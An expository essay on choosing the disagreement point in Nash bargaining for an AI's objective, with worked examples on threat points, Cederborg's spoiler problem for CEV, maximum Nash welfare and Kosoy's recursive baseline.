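In 1950 Nash took the disagreement point as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived it from the players' threats. Each player first commits to an action, or a lottery over actions, that they will carry out if the talks fail. The payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point, and the players then apply the product rule using that point. Both players foresee this, so each chooses the threat that leads to the best final bargain for themselves. A player may threaten something that would hurt them too, as long as it weakens the other player's position enough.

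Suppose the players are directly opposed, and rescale their utilities so that Ben's payoff is always the negative of Ann's. Any pair of threats then leads to payoffs of the form (x, −x), which the rule returns unchanged. Choosing threats therefore has exactly the same consequences as fighting it out. Ann wants x to be large and Ben wants it to be small, which gives

$$x^* = \max_s \min_t x(s,t) = \min_t \max_s x(s,t)$$

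where s and t are Ann's and Ben's threats, including lotteries. The left-hand expression is the most Ann can guarantee herself, and the right-hand one is the lowest payoff Ben can hold her to. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that they are equal in games with finitely many actions, and game theorists call the common number the minimax value. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, include this link between threats and minimax play among Nash's fundamental contributions.

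Suppose Ann guards the statue and Ben tries to remove it, each acting either by day or by night. The statue's chances of survival are as follows.

| | Ben comes by day | Ben comes by night |
|---|---|---|
| Ann guards by day | 90% | 20% |
| Ann guards by night | 30% | 60% |

Ann can give the statue a 48% chance of surviving, whatever Ben does, by guarding it in the daytime with probability 0.3. Ben can prevent her from doing better by coming in the daytime with probability 0.4. An AI that used Nash's threat point would keep the statue with probability 0.48, because that is the statue's chance of surviving a fight over it. If Ben bought better tools, the probability would fall.

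The same calculation works for part of any two-player game in which the players can pay each other. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, split such games into a contest and a joint project. If A and B are the two players' payoff tables, then

$$(A, B) = \left(\frac{A-B}{2}, \frac{B-A}{2}\right) + \left(\frac{A+B}{2}, \frac{A+B}{2}\right)$$

The value of the game is the minimax value of the contest plus the best result of the joint project. For example, suppose two hot-dog vendors choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach, split the customers equally, and earn $300 and $100. They make the most together, $680, when the first vendor takes the beach and the second takes the airport. Half each would be $340, but the contest is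 worth $100 to the first vendor and −$100 to the second, so they end up with $440 and $240. When two players are directly opposed, B = −A, the joint project is worth nothing, so the value of the game is just the value of the contest.

With more people, threats can be worth a lot. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, generalise the threat game to any number of players, again with money. In one of their examples, nobody can produce anything without a regulator's approval, and in a large economy the regulator's position is worth about 25% of total output. This is because a coalition of k of the n people that includes the regulator can either approve production, which gives its members k units and the others n − k, or block it, which gives everybody nothing. The difference between the two sides is therefore 2k − n or 0, whichever is larger, and its average over all sizes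 of coalition is about n/4. If production needs the approval of two regulators, their positions are together worth 42% of output. If either regulator's approval is enough, they are together worth 8.5%.

This regulator loses along with everyone else when production stops, and doesn't want it to stop. Punishing obstruction also helps. If the regulator is fined a fraction c of the lost output for blocking production, the value of its position is multiplied by (1 − c)², so a fine of half the lost output removes three-quarters of that value. A sincere spoiler would enjoy carrying out the threat, so a fine would start to reduce the value of the spoiler's position only once it outweighed that enjoyment.

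A threat can leave its target worse off than if nobody had bargained. In an example from *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023), two players would get 3 each if both pursued their own interests. One of them can instead threaten an action that leaves the other with −3 and themselves with 2. If that outcome counts as no agreement, bargaining gives the threatened player 2.5 and the threatener 4.75. Treutlein objects that this is agreement by coercion, which rational agents should refuse to reward, and that people often can't commit to carrying out threats. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) find enforcement much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts.

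That may justify the threat point as a prediction of what hard bargainers would do, but it seems perverse as part of an AI's objective. The AI would calculate how much each person could harm the others and reward people for that power, even if nobody made a threat. People would also have a reason to become more dangerous before the calculation.

### When moral theories do the bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt developed their version of Nash bargaining for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. The stakeholders are theories, and each has an exponent equal to the person's credence in it (the probability they assign to it being correct). Besides the anti-utopia point, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider two kinds of baseline. One is a fixed option, such as doing nothing or doing whatever would be best apart from morality. The other is the random dictator, a lottery that picks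 each theory with probability equal to the person's credence in it and selects the option that theory ranks highest.

When two theories disagree about two options, measuring gains from the anti-utopia point provably leads to exactly the random dictator's lottery. The same arithmetic gave the blocs of 90% and 10% their 90/10 lottery. Starting from the random dictator's lottery gives the same answer because that lottery is already efficient. So with two directly opposed parties, it doesn't matter which of these baselines we use.

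Other baselines can let an improbable theory dictate the choice. Suppose we have 99% credence in one theory and 1% in another, and each values its favourite of two options at 1 and the other option at 0. With the disagreement point at (−100, 0), the rule maximises

$$(u + 100)^{0.99}(1 - u)^{0.01}$$

where u is the first theory's utility. The formula peaks at u = −0.01, which is out of reach, so the rule takes the nearest available point, u = 0. The theory with 1% credence gets its favourite option for certain. This happens because the first theory fears disagreement so much that losing the whole dispute is a small matter by comparison. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the general condition for such results, but think it unclear whether real cases meet it, since no choice of disagreement point is uniquely compelling.

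The result also depends on how many questions are settled in one bargain. In another of their examples, Jenny has to choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving to the homeless and reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories that disagree on both questions. The donation matters much more under utilitarianism, while not killing matters far more under common-sense morality. If Jenny bargains over each question separately, starting from the anti-utopia point, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over both at once, she follows each theory on the question it gives more weight, and each scores 9 on a scale from −10 to 10.

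Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against Nash bargaining, because the answer depends on an arbitrary decision about how to group the choices. They also dislike that it rates dividing a donation and tossing a coin for the whole sum as equally good. They tentatively prefer a rule that puts the theories on a common scale and maximises expected value. For human stakeholders, though, the example is encouraging, because people who look directly opposed on every separate question may still have something to trade.

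### A random dictator for humanity

The random dictator has had its most serious test in a debate about what a superintelligent AI should aim for. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as that aim. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he describes an AI that would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better, to the extent that most of them would agree.

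People might still disagree after this improvement. For that case, Yudkowsky refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which delegates for different views negotiate. Each delegate has limited influence and can use it on the questions that matter most to the people it represents, so a small group with strong feelings can prevail over a large group with weak ones. In Yudkowsky's example, a determined minority could stop cruelty to animals if the majority didn't care much about it. The delegates have to negotiate as if a random draw among the votes would settle the matter, although no draw takes place. Without that assumption, any narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

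Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and morally deserves to suffer as much as possible. Their delegates plan to vote for the maximum punishment, and everyone has to act as if such a vote had some chance of deciding the outcome. The fanatics would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the heretics find the small chance more frightening, they agree, and nearly all the delegates vote for the lesser punishment. That punishment can be arbitrarily terrible, as long as the AI can think of something far worse, which a superintelligence presumably could.

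Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note added in 2023, with some simple numbers. Spoilers are 1% of the population. For everyone else Heaven is worth 1, nothing at all is worth 0 and Hell is worth −100. A random dictator would then give an ordinary person an expected utility of

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

which is worse than nothing. Ordinary people would therefore do better by letting the spoilers have all the world's resources, as long as the spoilers used them harmlessly. In Yudkowsky's words, the spoilers "can steal the entire future". Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

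Separate budgets have the same weakness. If the good and harm people do are proportional to the resources they control, 99% of the resources produce 0.99 of Heaven and the spoilers' 1% produces 0.01 of Hell. The total is again −0.01.

### What the spoilers can demand and what the product gives them

Yudkowsky's arithmetic shows that both sides would prefer total surrender over the baseline. They would also prefer many other deals over it, and a bargaining rule has to choose among them. Suppose there are ninety-nine ordinary people and one spoiler, who considers a harmless use of all resources, such as an enormous monument, half as good as Hell.

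| Outcome | Each ordinary person | Spoiler |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven | 1 | 0 |
| Monument | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hell | −100 | 1 |
| Random dictator | −0.01 | 0.01 |

Let q be the probability of the monument, with Heaven otherwise. Hell is such an expensive way of pleasing the spoiler that the best lottery doesn't include it. The rule maximises

$$(1.01 - q)^{99}(0.5q - 0.01)$$

and the slope of its logarithm is zero when 99/(1.01 − q) = 1/(q − 0.02), so q = 0.0299. Heaven gets about 97% of the probability and the monument about 3%. The spoiler can ask for everything, and the others would rather pay than face the baseline, but the product gives them nearly all of what there is to share.

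This reassuring result depends on counting people individually. If the designer instead treats the ordinary people and the spoilers as two parties with equal exponents, the monument's probability rises to 51.5%.

It also depends on Hell being only 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. Replace the monument with Cederborg's lesser punishment, and let the fanatics value it at half the maximum punishment. If the maximum punishment is R times as far below Heaven as the lesser one, the rule chooses the lesser punishment with probability

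$$q = 0.0001R + 0.0198$$

for R above 2, up to a limit of 1. Yudkowsky's numbers correspond to R = 101. Ordinary people would accept certain punishment in preference to the baseline once R reaches 100, but the product doesn't impose it until R is about 9,800. Between those values, the spoilers can demand everything without getting it. Above 9,800 Cederborg's conclusion holds for the product as well, however bad the lesser punishment is.

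The threshold grows roughly with the square of the spoilers' rarity, so for one person in eight billion it is about 6 × 10¹⁹. Whether an AI could invent something that much worse depends on people's utilities. If they regard all sufficiently extreme torments as about equally bad, R has a modest upper limit. If twice as many years of torment are always twice as bad, R has no obvious limit, and the rarity of spoilers eventually stops being enough protection.

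This trading works only if spoilers will accept something less than the maximum harm. If a spoiler values only the maximum harm, Heaven and the monument are equally worthless to them, and they can gain only if the chance of Hell rises for everybody else. The baseline is then already efficient, so the rule selects it, including its 1% chance of Hell, and ordinary people are left at −0.01. The same is true of a spoiler whose utilities are the exact reverse of everyone else's. Such a spoiler can't extort anything, but no deal with them can make everyone else better off either.

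Other disagreement points give very different results in the same example.

| Disagreement point | Utilities (ordinary, spoiler) | If the spoiler will accept the monument | If the spoiler values only harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, which the spoiler likes no more than Heaven | (0, 0) | Heaven 99%, monument 1% | Heaven 99.99%, Hell 0.01% |
| Random dictator | (−0.01, 0.01) | Heaven 97%, monument 3% | Heaven 99%, Hell 1% |
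| Each person's own worst outcome | (−100, 0) | Monument 100% | Heaven 99%, Hell 1% |
| Hell | (−100, 1) | Hell 100% | Hell 100% |

In the third row, using each person's own worst outcome as the baseline gives the spoiler the whole future. This baseline seemed safe when the spoiler could only oppose a policy, because it held them to 0.01. Measured from −100, replacing Heaven with the monument lowers each ordinary person's gain from 101 to 100, or about 1%, and even ninety-nine such losses don't outweigh what the spoiler gains. A designer who gave up the random dictator because of Cederborg's argument and chose this baseline instead would make matters worse.

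The first row is much safer, but only because this spoiler happens not to like an empty world. Someone who ranked an empty world above everything would bring back the veto. Cederborg's remedy changes which preferences count by giving people a say in how the AI uses other people's preferences about them.

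## The case for keeping the product of gains

One argument for the product of gains is that it can satisfy utilitarians and egalitarians at once. *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism* (Garrabrant, 2022) describes choosing an outcome without knowing which person we will be. A utilitarian in that position maximises the average of everyone's expected utility, weighted by the probability of being each person, while an egalitarian maximises the lowest expected utility.

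Unlike the Nash rule, the utilitarian and egalitarian rules need a scale for each person's utilities, and a bad scale can direct nearly all the resources to one person. If Cookie Monster gets an enormous number of units of utility from every cookie, a utilitarian spends nearly everything on cookies. If Oscar the Grouch hates everything and can never get more than a tiny fraction of a unit, an egalitarian spends nearly everything on Oscar. Garrabrant thinks we can make some progress on the probabilities and on where to put each person's zero, but has no direct way to find the scales.

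### Garrabrant's result

Suppose we know the probabilities and each person's zero point, we can use lotteries, and some outcome gives everyone more than zero. Garrabrant shows that we can then scale people's utilities so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian make the same choice, which is the Nash solution.

1. Start with any scales, and let A be the outcome with the highest average logarithm of utility. Everyone gets more than zero in A, because the logarithm falls without limit as utility approaches zero.
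2. Divide each person's utilities by what they get in A, so that everyone now gets exactly 1. This only adds a constant to each person's logarithms, so A still has the highest average.
3. Suppose another outcome, B, had an average utility of 1 + ε. Replacing A with a lottery that gives B with a small probability p would raise average utility by pε. Close to 1, a small change in utility changes its logarithm by almost the same amount, so the average logarithm would rise too. But A already has the highest, so B can't exist, and A is a utilitarian choice.
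4. An outcome that gave everyone more than 1 would have an average above 1, which is impossible. A is therefore an egalitarian choice as well.

In Nash's own example, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so we divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5.

| Deal | Bill | Jack | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Same, but Bill keeps the ball | 1.17 | 0.80 | 1.97 | 0.80 |
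| Same, but Bill also gives the box | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.87 | 0.67 |
| Same, but Jack keeps the knife | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.90 | 0.50 |

Nash's solution now has both the largest sum and the highest minimum. With three or more people, other outcomes may also have both for some choice of utility scales. Garrabrant corrected the essay on this point and proved that the Nash solution is the only such outcome if everyone must also end up with equal utility.

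One objection is that we worked out the scales from the answer. Someone who believes Bill's and Jack's satisfactions have a true common measure has no reason to divide them by 12 and 5. Garrabrant recommends the rule mainly for people who have no principled way to compare utilities, but adds that those who do might still want it for fairness.

Direct opposition can break the assumption that everyone can gain more than zero. If Ann and Ben's disagreement point is a real outcome on their line, both gains are 0, and no rescaling can make them 1. If the disagreement point is below the line, the theorem holds but adds little. Ann's and Ben's rescaled gains have the same sum in every outcome, so the utilitarian rule ranks all outcomes equally. The choice then depends entirely on the egalitarian rule, which uses the zeros we supplied.

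### Closer to the total or to the worst-off?

Rachmilevitch (2014), in *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian*, shows that the compromise favours the utilitarian side when there are two people whose utilities each run from 0 to 1. The Nash solution then always lies between the utilitarian choice and the choice made by a rule that gives half its weight to the sum of utilities and half to the lower of the two.

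For example, suppose two people can choose between outcomes worth (0, 1), (0.8, 0.68) and (1, 0.54), or any lottery over them, and both get 0 if they don't agree.

| Rule | First person | Second person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| Half and half | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| Nash | 0.89 | 0.62 | 1.51 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 0.54 | 1.54 |

In a 2023 paper, Rachmilevitch credits Lloyd Shapley with proving in 1969 that rescaling utilities can make the utilitarian and egalitarian choices meet at the Nash solution. Rachmilevitch also qualifies the claim about which choice is closer to the Nash solution, because the answer depends on the problem when the midpoint is defined differently. When two people share a pie, dividing each person's marginal utility at the Nash solution by their utility there gives the same ratio for both. The Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian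 choice if this ratio is below 1 and closer to the egalitarian choice if it is above 1.

With three people, the Nash solution may not lie between the utilitarian and egalitarian solutions. Suppose a whole pie is worth 10, 6 and 1 to three people, and each person's utility is proportional to their share. The utilitarian solution gives the first person the whole pie, and the egalitarian solution gives each person a utility of about 0.79. The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie, so the second person gets a utility of 2, more than under either of the other solutions.

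These results are a reply to utilitarians who regard the product as a disguised form of levelling down. The results don't help with Ann and Ben, because Rachmilevitch assumes that a single outcome has the highest total, and all of Ann and Ben's outcomes have the same total.

### Deep democracy

In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) makes a political case for this kind of compromise to people who want the long-term future to go well by their own values. It applies to those who can't align artificial general intelligence (AGI) to those values, or think doing so would be wrong. John suggests that they should support aligning AGI to "a process that is arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function".

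Under the product of gains, a 51% majority couldn't simply get its way, so people with unusual values would keep some influence over the future. How strongly people care would count, as well as how many of them there are. John also presents the proposal as a hedge against moral error, since a mistaken moral theory couldn't determine the whole outcome and destroy all the value in the world.

In discussion with readers, John said he had something like Nash bargaining in mind. Everyone would rate outcomes from 1 to 10, and the AI would choose the one with the highest product of ratings. Ideally, one bargain would cover everything people care about, so that they could give way on some questions to get what they wanted on others. He expects most conflicts to have compromises. People who want to spread nature and people who worry about the suffering of wild animals might agree on nature without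 sentient animals, or on improving the animals' welfare.

If two people's values are exact opposites, they cancel out when we add utilities, as John expects, but not when we multiply them. Suppose Ann and Ben are directly opposed, Dan agrees with Ann, and each person's utility is zero at their own worst outcome. Adding their utilities lets Dan break the tie and leaves Ben with nothing, while multiplying them gives Ben a third of what he could have had.

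Readers questioned John's choice of default, and one asked whether he would just exclude obstinate minorities. He agreed that defaults are a problem, especially with many people and many options, and said he hadn't thought much about it. He expected to have to sacrifice somebody, or one of the properties he wanted, to make the method workable. He cared more about the product favouring people's less satisfied preferences than about guaranteeing that nobody does worse than the default. He regretted that, without the guarantee, taking part might not be in everyone's interest. Dropping the guarantee also removes the reason a directly opposed stakeholder would accept the result.

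### A share for every group

Ben's third is the best argument for the product when people want opposite things. Aziz and colleagues describe each of n people as having 1/n of the power to decide, and members of a group can pool their shares. In *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018) give a short proof that the product rule respects both individual and pooled shares when we can use lotteries or divide resources.

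Let c be the outcome with the largest product of utilities and d any other outcome. Moving slightly from c towards d can't increase the sum of logarithms, which means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{u_i(d)}{u_i(c)} \le n$$

For any group of s people, d cannot give every member more than n/s times what they get in c, because their terms alone would then add up to more than n, which is impossible. So if half the population has identical preferences, each of them gets at least half of the most they could get.

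Fain and colleagues also show what happens without lotteries. In a small version of their example, twenty people must answer ten yes-or-no questions. Ten of them each care about a different question and get 1 if its answer is yes. The other ten want a no on every question, and they get 1 for each no and 0.1 for each yes. With lotteries, the product rule answers no to each question with probability 4/9. Each of the ten like-minded people then gets 5 on average, half of their maximum of 10.

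If every answer must be a definite yes or no, a single no leaves somebody with zero, which makes the whole product zero. The rule therefore selects yes for every question, and the like-minded half get 1 each, a tenth of what they could have had. With two people and two options, as with the statue, either choice leaves at least one of them with nothing.

*Fair Public Decision Making* (Conitzer, Freeman and Shah, 2016) offers a partial solution, which is to settle many issues together. It shows that the product rule then guarantees "proportionality up to one issue", meaning that each of n people gets at least 1/n of their maximum utility, or would if we changed the decision on one issue in their favour. If Ann and Ben disagree about ten equally important matters, each wins five, without a coin toss. An AI that makes many small decisions for the same people could share them out in this way.

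The guarantee is much weaker when one issue matters more than the rest. Suppose the statue is worth 100 to both Ann and Ben, and nine other disputes are worth 1 each. The largest product is 900, with one of them winning the statue and the other winning everything else. Whoever loses the statue gets about 8% of their maximum, but the guarantee still holds because changing that one decision would give them more than half of it. The product is also the same whichever of them wins the statue, so it can't settle who should. Fain and colleagues add that every outcome satisfies the guarantee when there are fewer issues than people, as when thousands of residents choose a handful of projects.

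The defence therefore works for repeated or divisible decisions but fails for a single large, irreversible one. A defender could still call for a lottery in that case. But Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, who are among the rule's strongest supporters, write in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (2019) that random allocations are hardly appropriate when people will use the outcome only once.

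### Counting the winners first

According to *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, methods that combine groups' utilities improve fairness and reduce dominance, but their behaviour depends strongly on the welfare function. Several changes to the product formula would prevent one person's zero gain from making the whole product zero, however much everyone else gains.

The usual fix is to maximise first the number of people who gain and then the product of their gains. Caragiannis and colleagues developed it for dividing indivisible things such as furniture, and it has worked well there. In 2016, a user of Spliddit, their fair-division website, complained that when three people valued five items equally, the site gave one person three items and the others one each. That division has a product of 3, while giving two people two items each and the third person one has a product of 4, so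 the Nash rule avoids the problem. Spliddit adopted the rule that May.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved that the result is always Pareto efficient and "envy-free up to one good", meaning that if you envy someone's bundle, removing one item from it would end your envy. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) describes maximum Nash welfare as the only rule based purely on people's utilities that avoids envy in this sense, and proves that this holds for any fixed number of people, even if several items may be removed. This is strong support for the rule, but it doesn't apply to the statue, because Ann and Ben both live with the same outcome and neither has a bundle for the other to envy. Fain and colleagues make this point about public goods in general.

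Caragiannis and colleagues think it very unlikely in practice that somebody must get zero. That is reasonable for four brothers dividing more than thirty pieces of furniture. But when people want directly opposite things and the disagreement point is a real outcome, somebody always gets zero or less.

Counting winners first rescues Cara's project, but it makes the number of people who gain more important than how much they gain. An option that gives two people 0.001 each beats one that gives a third person 100. If a town must choose between two options and each person's zero is the one they don't want, the method becomes majority voting, which deep democracy was supposed to avoid. If the town splits evenly, someone still has to choose a tie-breaker. *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2024) uses the same two steps when rules forbid some allocations, so the number of winners still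 comes first.

Losses remain a problem. *On the Hardness of Fair Allocation under Ternary Valuations* (2024) considers only non-negative utilities because the product "makes little sense" when some are negative. Banning losses still lets a spoiler who likes the status quo block everything. If we lift the ban and multiply only the winners' gains, ninety-nine people can impose any loss on the hundredth, because the formula leaves out that person's utility.

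### Adding a constant to every gain

Fain and colleagues instead add a constant ℓ to everyone's utility before multiplying, so the rule maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log(\ell + u_i)$$

A person with zero utility now contributes a factor of ℓ. Suppose ℓ = 1 and Cara's project is worth 1 to her, while Ann and Ben stay at zero. The product is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 with the project and 1 without it, so the project goes ahead.

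The constant also changes the result for the twenty people with ten questions. With ℓ = 1, the rule answers no to every question, so the like-minded half get 10 each and the others get nothing. Fain and colleagues argue that this may well be fairer, because the other half can't agree on what they want. But each of those people wanted only one answer out of ten, and it is hard to see why they should get nothing because they didn't all want the same one.

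If utilities are gains over a disagreement point, adding ℓ has the same effect as lowering everyone's disagreement utility by ℓ. The constant therefore reopens the question of where to measure from. Suppose ninety-nine people face a spoiler and the status quo is x = 0.1. If we allow losses of up to ℓ, the rule sets the policy at

$$x = 0.1 + 0.98\,\ell$$

up to a maximum of 1. With ℓ = 0.1 the policy rises to 0.198, and with ℓ = 1 the spoiler loses completely. In effect, ℓ is the most that anyone can lose for the good of others.

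The constant also weakens the proportional guarantee. For blocs of 90% and 10%, the majority's chance of getting its way rises from 0.9 to 0.9 + 0.8ℓ, so the minority gets nothing once ℓ reaches 1/8. John's ratings already include a constant because they run from 1 to 10. The worst outcome scores 1 and the range is 9, which is equivalent to ℓ = 1/9 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that value, if the possible compromises form a straight line between two extremes, any minority smaller than one in eleven of those who care gets nothing. A reader asked John about a case in which 49% of people want to spread nature, 1% care about the suffering of wild animals, and the rest don't mind. The 1% would have no influence. Rating outcomes from 0 to 10 would restore their share, but also the risk of a zero product.

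As ℓ gets very large, the rule approaches adding utilities, so the choice of ℓ determines how far the rule moves from the product towards the sum. Choosing ℓ requires a common scale, since a constant of 1 means nothing until we know what 1 is worth to each person. Fain and colleagues set each person's most valued single item at 1. *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (2021) reports earlier work that also used a constant of 1, but there is no reason to think 1 is always right. Fain and colleagues found that when various projects share a limited budget, no fixed constant guarantees every group something close to its fair share.

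### Paying the loser

Side payments change which outcomes are available but keep the Nash formula. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob have to divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. The Nash rule gives each of them 50 tokens, so Alice ends up with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. If they can pay each other, Bob should take all the tokens and give Alice $500 million. When people value money linearly and have enough of it, Nash bargaining means creating as much surplus as possible and splitting it equally.

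Suppose Ann would pay up to $1,000 to keep the statue, Ben would pay up to $400 to remove it, and the council will remove it if they don't agree, so removal is the disagreement point. Without payments, the statue is removed. With payments, Ann keeps the statue and gives Ben $700, which leaves each of them $300 better off than if it were removed. If the council were going to keep the statue anyway, there would be no deal, because Ben wouldn't offer enough. With payments, the statue therefore stays in both cases, but the disagreement point still determines whether Ann has to pay.

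They also make money a common scale, when the product was supposed to work without one. Ann may offer more because she is richer rather than because she cares more. The post suggests that people could instead trade weight in the objective that an AI pursues for them. Wealth would then matter less, but a designer would have to decide how much weight each person starts with.

Compensating someone usually loses some utility. Rachmilevitch gives the example of a university administrator who awards a job vacancy to one department and later favours the other in different decisions. If such transfers lose nothing, an egalitarian should maximise total utility first and equalise afterwards, and if they are impossible, the egalitarian should choose the most equal outcome directly. Rachmilevitch proves that, with two people, every compromise between these two approaches is the right starting point for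 some level of loss.

Payments can't help when opposition is complete. Ann and Ben can make a deal because both also want money. But if a spoiler's utility is the exact reverse of Ann's over everything, including payments, any deal that benefits Ann must hurt the spoiler, so they could never agree on a price.

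## The case for deriving the disagreement point from smaller groups

If nobody can compensate a spoiler for agreeing, the outcome of the bargain depends heavily on what the spoiler gets without an agreement. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calculating this instead of stipulating it. Each person's disagreement utility comes from the outcomes that the same rule would choose for slightly smaller groups. The calculations below are original unless credited to someone else.

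### How the recursion works

1. For a group of one, choose whatever that person likes best.
2. For a larger group, first solve the problem for every group that has one member fewer. In each of these solutions, the missing member doesn't exist.
3. Set each person's disagreement utility to the lowest utility they get in any of these solutions, including the one for the group without them. If a smaller group has several equally good solutions, use the one that is worst for that person.
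4. Maximise the product of gains over these disagreement utilities.

A person's lowest utility usually comes from the world without them, but always using that world can produce a disagreement point that is too good to improve on. Suppose two friends, Ann and Ben, have enough food for one of them to survive, and each would rather it were the other. Each assigns 1 to the other's survival, 0.5 to their own and 0 to both dying. Ben survives in the world without Ann, and Ann survives in the world without Ben, so each friend's utility is 1 in the world without them. No outcome gives both of them 1, because their utilities never add up to more than 1.5. Using each friend's lowest utility across the two worlds lowers the disagreement point to (0.5, 0.5), and the rule then selects a coin toss, which gives each friend an expected utility of 0.75.

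The minimum always avoids this problem. Each smaller group's solution gives everyone at least their disagreement utility, so at least one real outcome meets the requirement that nobody loses. It may still be impossible for everyone to gain.

In Ann and Ben's dispute, the statue stays in the world without Ben and is removed in the world without Ann. The disagreement point is therefore (0, 0), and the rule selects a coin toss.

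### One person who wants nobody to exist

In Kosoy's main example, n selfish people each get 1 if they exist and 0 if they don't. A spoiler's utility is minus the number of them who exist. A selfish person gets 0 in the world without them, and the spoiler gets −n in the world without the spoiler, because all the others exist. If each selfish person exists with probability p, the rule maximises

$$p^n (n - np)$$

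The slope of the logarithm is zero when n/p = 1/(1 − p), so p = n/(n + 1). With ninety-nine selfish people, each has a 99% chance of existing. The expected number who don't exist is n/(n + 1), which is less than one however large the population. The same spoiler would get an empty world if that were the disagreement point.

### Several spoilers

Now suppose there are k spoilers, who all want the selfish people not to exist and don't care about each other. A selfish person's disagreement utility is still 0. But a spoiler's now comes from a world that contains the other k − 1 spoilers, who have already won some concessions. If the selfish people exist with probability b in that world, the rule maximises pⁿ(b − p)ᵏ, which gives p = bn/(n + k). Adding the spoilers one at a time gives

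$$p = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{n}{n+i}$$

For 100 selfish people and 10 spoilers, p is about 0.59. It would be 0.91 if every spoiler's disagreement utility were fixed at −n. The gap grows with the population, even if the proportion of spoilers stays the same.

| Selfish people | Spoilers | Chance of existing, by the recursion | Chance with spoilers fixed at −n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
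| 10,000 | 100 | 60% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.7% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 99% |

In a world of selfish people, the recursion can withstand one spoiler but fails if there are enough of them. With any fixed share of spoilers, everyone's chance of existing, p, tends to zero as the population grows. When there are few spoilers, p is roughly e^(−k²/2n) for k spoilers and n selfish people, so it falls substantially once k is close to the square root of n. Among eight billion selfish people, about 105,000 spoilers would halve everyone's chance of existing. That is one person in 76,000, far below the 1% in Yudkowsky's example.

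### People who share a goal

The result is very different if the spoilers' opponents agree with one another. Kosoy also considers n altruists, whose utility is the number of altruists who exist, facing one spoiler. She gives the expected number who exist as

$$n\left(1 - \frac{1}{(n+1)!}\right)$$

This figure fits a version of the proposal in which people outside the smaller group still exist but the rule ignores their preferences. In the original version they are absent, so a world without one altruist contains at most n − 1 of them. Let Dₙ be the expected number of altruists missing from the solution. Each altruist then gains 1 + Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ over their disagreement utility, and the spoiler gains Dₙ. Maximising the product gives

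$$D_n = \frac{1 + D_{n-1}}{n+1}, \qquad D_0 = 0$$

| Number of people facing the spoiler | Expected number missing: selfish | Altruists, original version | Altruists, Kosoy's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.00000025 |

Kosoy's conclusion that altruists do better than selfish people holds in both versions, though their advantage is much smaller in the original. This is because each altruist has allies who would carry on without them, so altruists have high disagreement utilities and refuse to give up much.

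The same thing happens in a dispute about a public matter. Suppose n people want to keep the statue, k want to remove it, and nobody cares about anything else. With p(n, k) as the chance of keeping it, the recursion gives

$$p(n,k) = \frac{n\,p(n,k-1) + k\,p(n-1,k)}{n+k}$$

This equals the probability that n + k random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than n. For a hundred people, it compares with the ordinary product rule as follows.

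| Keep / remove | Chance of keeping it, measured from each person's worst outcome | Chance by the recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 51% | 64% |
| 55 / 45 | 55% | 96% |
| 60 / 40 | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 90 / 10 | 90% | over 99.9% |

In a town of a million, even a 50.1% majority would get its way with probability above 99.9%. The recursion therefore comes close to majority rule in large populations. Minorities lose their proportional share, which was the best argument for the product when people want opposite things.

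Deriving the disagreement point from smaller groups deals very well with the spoiler who would accept a monument in place of Hell. When the disagreement point was each person's own worst outcome, that spoiler got the monument for certain. In the version of the recursion that ignores people instead of deleting them, one ordinary person facing the spoiler still ends up with the monument, but the chance of the monument falls to 1/3 with two ordinary people, 1/12 with three, and about 10⁻¹⁵⁸ with ninety-nine. Making Hell worse doesn't help the spoiler, because Hell affects the disagreement point only in the group with one ordinary person.

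### Objections to imagining people away

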